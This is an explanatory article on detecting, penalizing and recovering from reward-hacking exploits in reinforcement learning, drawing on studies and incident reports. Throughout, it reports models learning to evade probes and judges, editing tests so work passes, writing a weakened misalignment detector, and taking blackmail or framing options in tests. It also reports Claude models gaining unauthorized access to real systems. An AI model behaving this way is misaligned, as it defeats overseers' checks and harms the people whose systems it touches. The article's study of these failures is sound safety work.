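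#### Random mistakes and predictable ones

In the most useful comparison, Wong and colleagues made artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that the detectors were right 90 or 70 percent of the time. These suppressed the exploit at least as well as the probe and the judge, even when those two had been at least as accurate before training. The model can learn to cause a probe's or judge's mistakes because they follow a pattern, but it can't learn to cause random ones.

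With the judge as detector, the model's exploits began to look more legitimate. The share that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed neatly labeled test cases rose from 5 to 21 percent. Both features were correlated with lower judge accuracy, but only at about −0.03, so neither explains much of the judge's failure. Long code comments had a somewhat stronger link with the judge's mistakes, but they didn't become more common, so how the model got past the judge is still only partly explained.

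The probe failed in two stages. At first, the model moved toward exploits the probe would have missed anyway. Later, after the exploit had become the main behavior, the model's internal activity shifted so that the probe scored the same kind of text lower. This happened even though the model received only a number at the end of each answer and had no direct access to the probe.

Developers who can't explain an exploit usually have recordings of it, so they can train a probe on those. Wong and colleagues tried this with answers from three earlier runs. The new probe suppressed the exploit when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the network's activity again shifted away from what the probe could detect. The exploit rate can therefore be low even while the probe is getting worse at detecting the exploit.

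#### Stronger penalties and stronger judges

The size of the penalty mattered roughly as the formula suggests. At half the usual size, light and infrequent penalties didn't reduce the exploit at all. A penalty of 1.5 is smaller than the gap of 1.95 between the exploit and an honest attempt, so even a perfect detector couldn't have closed the gap. Doubling the penalty suppressed more exploits, but when the doubled penalty was also proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that kept the score low.

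Training worked better with a more capable detector. With Qwen3 235B as the detector, the trained model solved 12.7 percent of test problems, barely more than before training. With GLM 5.1, a stronger model, it solved 19.4 percent. The two detectors had been about equally accurate on examples collected before training, so that accuracy was a poor predictor of how well they would hold up.

Developers can keep a second judge out of training and use it to check whether the first one still works. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 43 percent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 percent for three judges kept out of training. A spare judge would have caught some of the exploits the first one missed, but it would also have missed many of them.

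The same researchers then combined their best ideas (easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge) and applied them to two other tasks. On medical questions, the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and the improved setup reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, the exploit was to add many invented facts, and the improved judge suppressed it fully. A probe helped little on this second task. It had recognized 68 percent of the exploits in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as the model learned.

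*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a better result for probes. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, though with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent. Putting the probe directly into the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, worked much less well, and most of those runs eventually failed. This method lets training directly shift the model's internal activity into forms the probe misses. By step 720, every probe used this way had stopped flagging known examples of hacking at its original threshold, even in runs where hacking remained rare.

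Penalizing what a language model writes in its reasoning carries an extra risk that the model will learn to hide its intent and continue the behavior.

### Where a penalty can fail

A behavior can survive even when the detector works perfectly. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues described five stages through which reinforcement learning removes a behavior. Each stage depends on the one before, so the behavior survives if any stage fails.

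1. *Opportunity.* Training has to include situations in which the agent would use the exploit. If the Q\*bert bug needs a particular opening and no training episode begins that way, the detector never gets a chance to fire.
2. *Departure.* The agent sometimes has to do something else. If all 16 answers to a problem use the exploit and the detector flags all 16, they score the same, and a method that compares them with each other learns nothing. A penalty is therefore best introduced before the exploit becomes universal.
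3. *Reward change.* Doing something else has to earn more. This is the stage that the formula describes, and a penalty can fail here because it is too small, because the detector misses exploits, or because false alarms hit honest work.
4. *Update.* The difference in reward has to change the policy. Many training methods limit how far the policy can move at once, so a rare success may have little effect. In a long episode, a single penalty at the end also gives little information about which of many actions caused it.
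5. *Generalization.* The change has to carry over to situations outside the training episodes. An agent may stop using an exploit on the levels where it was penalized and go on using it elsewhere.

Brown and colleagues arrived at this account after a puzzling result. They had language models debate before a judge and told them to answer medical questions wrong on purpose. The models did this clumsily and often revealed why they had chosen an answer. The judge noticed and gave them low scores, and they followed the instruction less often as training went on, which suggests that the penalty was working. But what the models learned on medical questions had stopped carrying over to the other questions, and vice versa, so they improved very slowly on whichever kind appeared less often in training. Changing the mix of questions gradually reduced the behavior.

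Their experiment concerns deliberate failure on the researchers' instructions, which is different from an exploit. Still, it shows why a falling exploit rate on the penalized tasks isn't enough. Developers should also test situations the penalty never covered. Brown and colleagues warn that punishing attempts that fail because the grader notices them can make the agent better at the behavior, since subtler attempts escape punishment.

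### The comparison with policing

Detectors arguably don't need to be nearly perfect. Police don't have to catch every thief, as long as theft is usually a bad bet and thieves can't tell when it is a good one. By the same reasoning, developers can leave some flaws in their environments if they catch most attempts to exploit them, investigate suspicious cases, update the detector, and occasionally set traps in environments with flaws they already know about. An agent might then get away with an exploit in some environment, but it would have no way of knowing which one.

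The reply is that training teaches the agent exactly that. Suppose that a detector always fires on exploits in 90 percent of tasks and never in the other 10 percent, with no false alarms. Using the same rewards and a penalty of 3, the three possible strategies earn

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always exploit | $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.80$ |
| Never exploit | $1.55$ |
| Exploit only where the detector never fires | $0.9 \times 1.55 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 1.745$ |

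If the agent can't tell the tasks apart, honesty is its best strategy. But if anything in a task reveals which kind it is, using the exploit selectively is better. The agent doesn't have to reason about this or know that a detector exists, because training reinforces the exploit where it goes unpunished and suppresses it elsewhere.

The experiments by Wong and colleagues support both sides. Their random detectors made unpredictable mistakes and worked well given their accuracy. Their realistic detectors had regular blind spots, and the model found them. The argument holds only to the extent that developers can make the detector's mistakes unpredictable. Updating the detector during training may help, but *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* suggests this only as future work.

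Even if developers police cheating successfully, the agent may behave well only because cheating doesn't increase its reward in training. Whether that is good enough depends on where they intend to use it.

### Making honest work pay more

Developers can also make an exploit unprofitable by leaving the penalty at zero and raising $H$, the reward for honest work, until it exceeds $X$.

A Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained in 2022 shows how this can happen. OpenAI first trained the agent to imitate videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining useful items. Players craft tools by combining materials, and they need simple tools to make better ones. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that makes an item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player clicks on the item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills.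 The item isn't real and the player can't use it, but the reward check counted it.

An agent that had learned from the full range of videos discovered this phantom crafting and got stuck. It collected the reward for a crafting table without having a table, so it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe. But when training started from a model that had specialized in the first few minutes of play, phantom crafting didn't take hold. These agents were already good at making basic tools, which led to further tools and much more reward. Dharna and colleagues conclude that an agent at this stage would abandon the glitch if it came across it again, because it needs a real table to earn the rewards for further tools.

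Wong and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same effect when they replaced some of their hard programming problems with easier ones, without using a detector or changing the reward check. The exploit took over in 60 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent on the hard problems, and about 70 steps later on average. The model got more reward from honest answers, so the exploit had less of an advantage.

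Whether penalizing an exploit works depends on how much the agent gains from it. A phantom table was worth little compared with what an agent could do with a real one. The Q\*bert bug earned close to a million points, while the best network from the same experiment that did not use the bug averaged 16,673. No amount of practice on the first few levels would have closed that gap.

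## Keeping, retraining or discarding the agent

After developers repair an environment, the agent will keep taking the actions that used to earn reward until further training makes them less likely. Developers can keep the agent as it is, continue training it in the repaired environment, return to an earlier saved copy, or discard both the agent and its scores.

Keeping the agent requires no work at first, but it only makes sense if the agent can do the task without the exploit. The Q\*bert network that found the blinking platforms played poorly whenever the bug failed to appear, so it would probably play poorly in every episode once the bug was fixed. An agent that uses an exploit on only a few of its tasks may be worth keeping, as long as it will never be used anywhere that still has the flaw.

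### Continuing in the repaired environment

More training preserves whatever else the agent has learned. Once the exploit no longer earns reward, any behavior that does should gradually replace it, but the agent has to try that behavior first.

Suppose that training compares 16 answers to the same problem, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, and that the repaired grader gives reward only for correct answers. If the agent still uses the old exploit in a share $q$ of its answers, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

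$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-q)\,s\bigr)^{16}.$$

In every other group, all 16 answers score zero and the update has nothing to reinforce.

| Answers that still use the exploit | Groups with a success if $s$ = 35% | Groups with a success if $s$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 33% |
| 79% | 71% | 16% |
| 96% | 20% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.08% |

An agent that cheats half the time should recover quickly, but one that cheats almost every time may need a very long training run and may also have lost some of its ability to do the task honestly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models abandoned correct solutions as they learned to cheat, which would push $s$ toward the right-hand column. At some point, starting again from an earlier copy takes less training than retraining the current agent.

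### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent from partway through training. Returning to one loses everything the agent learned afterward, good and bad. The last checkpoint that never used the exploit is the obvious choice, though a low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee that a copy is free of the exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues used an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model also receives the program that tests its answer, and it can edit that program. When the researchers trained eight language models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

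They then added a common preparatory stage, in which the other models imitated solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of those solutions cheated. After the imitation stage, the models almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the test, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96.3 percent of problems. The same model had not learned to cheat without the imitation stage.

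A developer who went back to the checkpoint between the two stages would therefore have had a model with a cheating rate near zero but a strong tendency to start cheating again. Llama3.1-8B was an exception and stayed near zero throughout. Fixing this one test might not be enough either, because Khalifa and colleagues found that the cheating carried over to other coding tasks.

Developers could check a candidate checkpoint by briefly training copies of it and of a much older checkpoint in an environment with a planted flaw. If the newer one finds the flaw far sooner, it may already have picked up the habit of exploiting flaws, though it may also just be more capable.

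### Discarding the agent, its scores and its outputs

Discarding the agent wastes the computing time used to train it, but it is the only option that removes the policy completely. Developers should also discard the agent's scores, along with any average or ranking that includes them, and reconsider decisions they based on those scores. If they chose a learning rate because it produced the highest-scoring run, and that run found the exploit, they have no evidence that the rate was good.

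An agent's outputs can still affect other models after developers discard the agent, if those models are trained on them. Before using o4-mini's roughly 16,000 solutions, Khalifa and colleagues removed all but the 15,599 that passed the test. The roughly 190 cheating solutions also passed, because in those cases the model had edited the test. OpenAI's goblins spread in a similar way, through answers that a faulty grader had scored highly.

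Removing most of the bad examples can help, even if some remain. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied how many of them cheated. When 5 percent (100 examples) cheated, Qwen2.5-3B later cheated on about 19 percent of problems. When 10 or 20 percent did, it and a related coding model cheated on 45 to 52 percent.

Some developers might want to preserve the agent's skills by having a fresh model imitate its honest work. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* points out that imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so developers can check each one more carefully. But it also warns about subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. The risk seems greatest when student and teacher started from the same base model.

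### Storing the exploit in removable parameters

Developers who retrain from a checkpoint can also prepare for the exploit to return. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRAFT, that lets the agent learn the exploit in a part of the network that developers later delete.

1. Before training, they add two sets of new neurons to the network, called "retain" and "forget", and freeze the original parameters.
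2. Both sets are active while the agent works on its tasks, and the detector never changes the reward.
3. When the detector flags an episode, the update changes only the forget set. Otherwise, it changes both.
4. They also train the agent with only the retain set active, usually on a different task that has no exploit, so that this set learns to work alone.
5. After training, they delete the forget set.

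One experiment used a version of Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game and a detector that recognized only one trick, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. When the detector was used to penalize the model, the model gave up that trick completely, but on about 26 percent of problems it removed the rule about using each number once. Anyone relying on the detector would have thought the model was honest.

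With GRAFT, the full network cheated on up to 38 percent of problems. After the researchers deleted the forget set of neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the remaining network solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model had before training. When the researchers updated both sets of neurons on every episode and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22 percent of problems, so having two sets was not enough by itself.

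This is promising for unexplained exploits because the detector only has to recognize some of the cheating, and nobody has to know why the cheating works. In the arithmetic game, the undetectable tricks probably never spread because the model already had an easy trick that earned full reward. But Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, and agents trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than agents trained with a penalty. The experiments also used small models and simple monitors, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog. And the method needs the extra neurons in place from the start, so it can't remove an exploit that the agent has already learned elsewhere in its network.

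### When cheating spreads to other behavior

A language model that learns to cheat may also change in ways unrelated to the exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments.

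The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. When they asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems to require wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by storing the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. They then measured misalignment in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking trading rules.

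Misalignment rose as the model started to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to, so reinforcement learning on code alone was not enough to cause the rise. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after test, though the runs that cheated may have differed in other ways.

Hu and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), by Qi, Wright and colleagues, as evidence that reward hacking could generalize to autonomous cyberattacks, and that a model can use its tools to get around a judge rather than just write answers that fool it. Anthropic shared the study in August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed those incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness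 to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The incidents don't show that learning to cheat in training caused the harmful actions.

Later training may hide wider misbehavior without removing it. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their model further on human feedback, it behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned in programming tasks. Anthropic later had automated researchers develop training methods against ten alignment failures. Early results were encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

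It is also hard to check whether a newer model has lost the behavior. Anthropic built a simulation of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and ran two later models in it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company found concerning. Whenever they took harmful actions, they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would have behaved if they had believed it was real.

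### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could prevent much of the wider misbehavior with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still learns the exploit, and the developers remove the permission from the prompt when training ends. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating increased misalignment, and that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude.

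The usual explanation is that the model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with dishonesty and other bad behavior. On this account, training reinforces all of these when the model cheats after a warning, but not when it has permission, because cheating is then part of the task.

In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained with prompts that permitted cheating did cheat, but they were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

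They also tried to give the model this attitude in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix flaws. Afterward, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became *more* misaligned than a model without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment tests, and the five runs of the ordinary model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all belong to the four document runs in only 1 of the

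$$\binom{9}{4} = 126$$

ways of dividing nine runs, which is a probability of 0.8 percent. A model's stated opinion of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to what learning that exploit has done to it.

Inoculation can't undo past training, so it is mainly useful to developers who retrain from an earlier checkpoint and expect the exploit to return. They can permit the exploit in the prompt without understanding how it works. But Jose and Stastny cite research showing that complicated traits may need specific prompts, and a specific prompt is hard to write for an exploit nobody can explain.

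A related method also tries to stop the model from learning to cheat. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers with a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on those answers as if the prompt had permitted it. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehavior.

### Agents that side with the grader

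After a repair, an agent may behave well because it has adopted the developers' aims or because the grader now rewards good behavior. Its scores would look the same in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by making what the grader rewards conflict with what someone else wants.

They took two copies of a model and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader liked a certain style of code, $f$, while its developers preferred the opposite, $\neg f$. The other learned the reverse. They then measured how often each copy used $f$:

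$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is what the copy believes the grader wants and $D$ is what it believes the developers want. If the first copy uses the style in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 70 points. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

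The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, its beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept the promise much more than they had early on. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may therefore reduce this tendency, even if the model had not yet used any known exploit.

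The measure also changes when a model learns to cheat. In one test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5. The growing gap may also not be typical of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

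Højmark and colleagues distinguish cheating from caring about the grader. A coding agent may have learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" without ever considering the grader. Such a narrow habit should be much easier to remove than a general interest in reward.

#### Traits that come along with the exploit

An exploit can also make other traits more common just by occurring alongside them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with an equation that George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form, it is

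$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an episode shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the factor by which training makes that kind of episode more likely, and a bar means an average.

Suppose that 10 percent of episodes use an exploit, and that one round of training doubles their weight. A pointless pause occurs in 20 percent of the exploit episodes and 5 percent of the others. The round raises the share of all episodes containing the pause from 6.5 to 7.7 percent, although the pause adds no reward.

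The equation also suggests that once a repair stops the exploit from raising reward, the pause no longer goes together with higher reward. Its covariance with $w$ falls to about zero, so it stops spreading, but training won't reduce it unless it lowers the agent's reward. Continued training can therefore remove an exploit and leave behind habits that spread with it. Developers who don't know how the exploit works will find it especially hard to tell which of the agent's odd habits were part of it.

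Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Variety does little to reinforce a trick that works in only one game, but an interest in what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy mathematical model.

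### Exploits that the agent does not recognize

The experiments on wider misbehavior used language models that could tell they were cheating. Jose and Stastny hinted at the tricks in their prompt. The Q\*bert network, by contrast, had learned only from screen images and game scores. It presumably had no concept of a rule, so learning the bug could hardly have made it more dishonest.

This is an inference, but one of Jose and Stastny's control experiments supports it. They trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and when the model later learned to cheat, it adopted those views. The traits that spread seem to depend on what the model already associates with cheating, so a network without such associations should not pick up other traits when it learns to cheat.

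Language models are a harder case, because a model may understand an exploit that its developers don't. OpenAI's models used weaknesses in an internal system for more than two months before the company noticed. But the model that learned to answer every question with "Thought Process:" may just have drifted toward whatever its judge approved. The developers' failure to understand an exploit isn't evidence either way about whether the model understands it.

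An experiment could separate the effect of the exploit from the effect of recognizing it. Researchers would start with a language model and a grader that gives full marks to any answer containing a certain harmless word. Ward and colleagues have built a toy version of this setup, in which a model earns extra reward for words such as "indeed". One group of models would get no explanation. The prompt for a second group would explain that the word triggers a bug in the grader, without permitting or forbidding its use, because permission could act as an inoculation. A third group would train with a grader without the bug.

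Once the first two groups used the word in nearly every answer, the researchers would remove the sentence about the bug and give all three groups Jose and Stastny's misalignment tests. If recognition is what matters, only the second group should get worse. With five runs in each group, there is a 1 in 252 chance that all five informed runs would score worse than all five uninformed runs by luck.

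The researchers would also have to check whether the uninformed models had worked out the trick, by reading their reasoning and asking them about the word. Misalignment that appeared only after those models began to mention a bug would support the inference. If they became misaligned without any sign of having noticed a bug, the inference would probably be wrong, and developers would have to worry about wider misbehavior even after exploits that nobody, including the model, appears to understand.

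## Choosing a response

Developers usually have to respond to an unexplained exploit before they know which response suits its cause. The table compares the options.

| | Investigate the cause | Patch the environment | Penalize the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must know first | How to reproduce the exploit, or at least have a recording of it | The mechanism for a repair, the trigger for a block, neither for a general change | A sign that reliably separates the exploit from honest work |
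| Main cost | Skilled people's time, possibly for nothing | Writing and testing the patch, and sometimes a changed task | Running a detector on every episode, plus false alarms |
| Speed | Hours to years | Often hours to write, but weeks to test with new training runs | Hours if a suitable detector exists |
| If the guess about the cause is wrong | A test contradicts it, and the team has lost some time | The exploit returns in another form, or honest work fails | Little changes, because the detector doesn't depend on the cause |
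| What it teaches about other environments | Where else to look for the same flaw | A repair may work wherever the same code runs, but a block often fits only one environment | The detector may find similar behavior, but not the flaw behind it |

An exploit can continue while a team investigates it, so in practice the team picks a patch or a penalty for now and decides separately whether to look for the cause.

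If the team knows the trigger and can change the environment, a patch is usually the better temporary measure. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if breaking a safety rule still increases the agent's reward after penalties, training can favor treating the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical, but Wong and colleagues saw detectors weaken in much this way. A patch, by contrast, keeps working however long training continues. A penalty makes more sense when the team can't change the environment, for example because it is a commercial game.

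### When the cause is worth looking for

Suppose that a team has already blocked an exploit. Looking for the cause is worthwhile if

$$p\,(r_{\text{block}} - r_{\text{repair}})\,L > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of finding the cause, $r_{\text{block}}$ is how many times the team expects the exploit to return in some form with only the block in place, $r_{\text{repair}}$ is the same number after a proper repair, $L$ is the loss each time, and $C$ is the cost of looking.

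Here is an example with invented numbers. In each environment that has the flaw, the exploit has a 25 percent chance of returning within a year if the team only blocks the exploit, and a 5 percent chance if the team repairs the flaw. Each return requires 20 hours of work. The team could spend a 40-hour week on an investigation that has a 30 percent chance of success.

| | One game in a benchmark | A component that 200 training environments share |
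|---|---|---|
| Expected returns with a block | 0.25 | 50 |
| Expected returns with a repair | 0.05 | 10 |
| Expected saving from investigating | 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2 hours | 0.3 × 40 × 20 = 240 hours |
| Cost of investigating | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Investigate? | No | Yes |

The two columns have the same bug, investigators and chance of success, and differ only in the number of environments. The answer changes at 34 environments.

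The figure of 50 returns is probably too high, because a team that saw the same exploit return in several environments would suspect the shared component and act before it returned in the rest. But a successful investigation needs to prevent only seven returns to justify the week spent on it.

The answer for the game can change too. If a single recurrence of the exploit ruined a training run and wasted the equivalent of 700 hours, investigating would be worthwhile even for one environment. If 50 laboratories used the benchmark, the expected saving across all of them would be 60 hours, more than the investigation would take. The team that found the exploit would still save only 1.2 of those hours, so it would have little reason of its own to investigate.

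#### Setting the time limit

The chance of success falls as an investigation drags on, because each fruitless day makes it more likely that the team can't find the cause at all. Suppose that there is an even chance that the cause is within the team's reach, and that if it is, each day has a 1 in 6 chance of revealing it. (This gives the 30 percent chance over five days.) After $n$ days without success, the chance of finding the cause on the next day is

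$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{(5/6)^n}{(5/6)^n+1}.$$

The chance that another day's work will find the cause starts at 8.3 percent and falls to 4.8 percent by the sixth day. For the shared component, knowing the cause would save 40 × 20 = 800 hours, so another eight-hour day is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 1 percent. The team should therefore give up after 16 days. For the single game, knowing the cause would save only four hours, so even a day that was certain to succeed would take more time than it saved.

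Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but a rough estimate for each step helps developers decide what to try first. If a one-hour test on a second emulator has a 10 percent chance of revealing the cause and 20 hours of tracing memory has a 30 percent chance, the emulator test should come first.

*Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), a guide to investigating failures in spacecraft testing, includes a checklist for closing a case without finding the cause. Engineers list every troubleshooting step they considered but skipped because of cost, schedule or risk. For each one, they estimate how likely it was to reveal the cause and explain why they skipped it. This makes it much harder to call an investigation exhaustive when engineers skipped the most promising test only because it was inconvenient.

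The formula treats an investigation as either a success or a failure, but a partial answer can be valuable. In one of Hecht's examples, engineers trace a failure to a bad solder joint without finding out why the joint was bad. They can still repair that joint and inspect the others. Similarly, a team that traces an exploit to the emulator knows which other games to check, even if it never finds the faulty line. Hecht also warns that stopping early can be expensive, because engineers may then have to guard against every possible cause.

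### How spacecraft engineers handle unexplained failures

Failures in spacecraft tests sometimes disappear before anyone can explain them, and engineers can rarely repair a spacecraft after launch. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) handled such failures on missions including Viking, Voyager and Galileo.

Engineers gave every failure report two ratings. The effect rating, from 1 to 3, described how badly the failure would have harmed the mission if it had happened in flight, ignoring any backup systems. The other rating described how well they understood the cause and how sure they were of the fix:

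| Rating | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain |

A failure with a significant or major effect (2 or 3) and an uncertain fix (3 or 4) became a "Red Flag". The project manager then had to sign a statement describing the remaining risk and the reasons for accepting it. Fewer than 5 percent of reports reached management this way. Engineers also had to rate any unrated report that had been open for 60 days, so nobody could avoid the decision by leaving a report unfinished.

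Under this scheme, a failure that nobody understands is not a Red Flag if the fix is certain, but a well-understood failure is one if the fix is doubtful. Hecht describes a way to be nearly certain of a fix without knowing the cause, called a *worst-case change-out*. Engineers work out which parts could have caused the failure and replace all of them. A software team could do something similar by replacing both the emulator and the grader.

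NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used nearly the same ratings but was less confident about fixes for unknown causes. Its *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) defines rating 2 as meaning that the failure may recur, although the instructions for the accompanying form still describe it as having "no possibility of recurrence." A later Goddard handbook, *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019), goes further and defines a Red Flag as any failure that engineers can't verify or reproduce, or whose root cause they can't determine or correct.

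The stricter definition seems better for exploits. Training searches for ways past a patch and reinforces any it finds, whereas the spacecraft doesn't search for another way to fail after engineers replace a suspect part. Developers can therefore rarely be certain of a fix for a flaw they don't understand.

#### Rating the Q\*bert bug

The Q\*bert bug would get the highest effect rating for anyone who wanted to publish the agent's score, because eight lucky episodes out of 30 account for nearly all of it. No one has confirmed the cause yet, so the other rating depends on the patch.

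Adding random delays to the controls might make the bug rarer, but nobody could be sure it would disappear. That is a rating of 4 and a Red Flag. If the team instead ended every episode as soon as the last cube on the first level changed color, the agent could never reach the moment when the bug appears. That is a rating of 2, which is not a Red Flag at JPL but is one under Leitner's definition. This option also has a serious drawback, because it would remove every later level from the game.

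Hecht calls a failure *unverified* when engineers can't tell whether the spacecraft or the test equipment was at fault, typically because it doesn't happen again. If they can repeat the failure and trace it to one or the other but still can't explain it, it is a failure of unknown root cause. The Q\*bert bug stopped being unverified in this sense once a player reproduced it on a real console, though its root cause remained unknown.

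A score can justify a risk rating before anyone has seen an exploit. NASA advises Goddard's engineers to record a risk when a part performs differently from comparable parts in testing and nobody can explain why. The Q\*bert network that found the bug averaged more than 15 times as many points as the better of its two siblings. That difference would have justified a closer look even if nobody had watched a recording.

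### What AI developers report doing

Anthropic has described several cases in which it understood enough of the cause to act. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It concluded that the habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before resuming training.

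By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the shared code behind its environments, and found other problems in that code along the way.

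In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the shared code. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them. The expected-cost rule favors even an effort this long when a fault may affect many environments at once.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. A second reviewer might have caught some of these mistakes. NASA describes an independent review of JPL's failure reports in which reviewers can send a report back up the chain if they find a reason to.

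After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some of its model work over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. In July, by contrast, OpenAI patched the weaknesses it knew about and continued training.

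#### A behavior without a known cause

A company can disclose that it did not find a cause, as Anthropic did after investigating its own incidents. Its model Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Biased reasoning is not in itself an exploit, but the investigators were similarly unable to explain behavior they could see.

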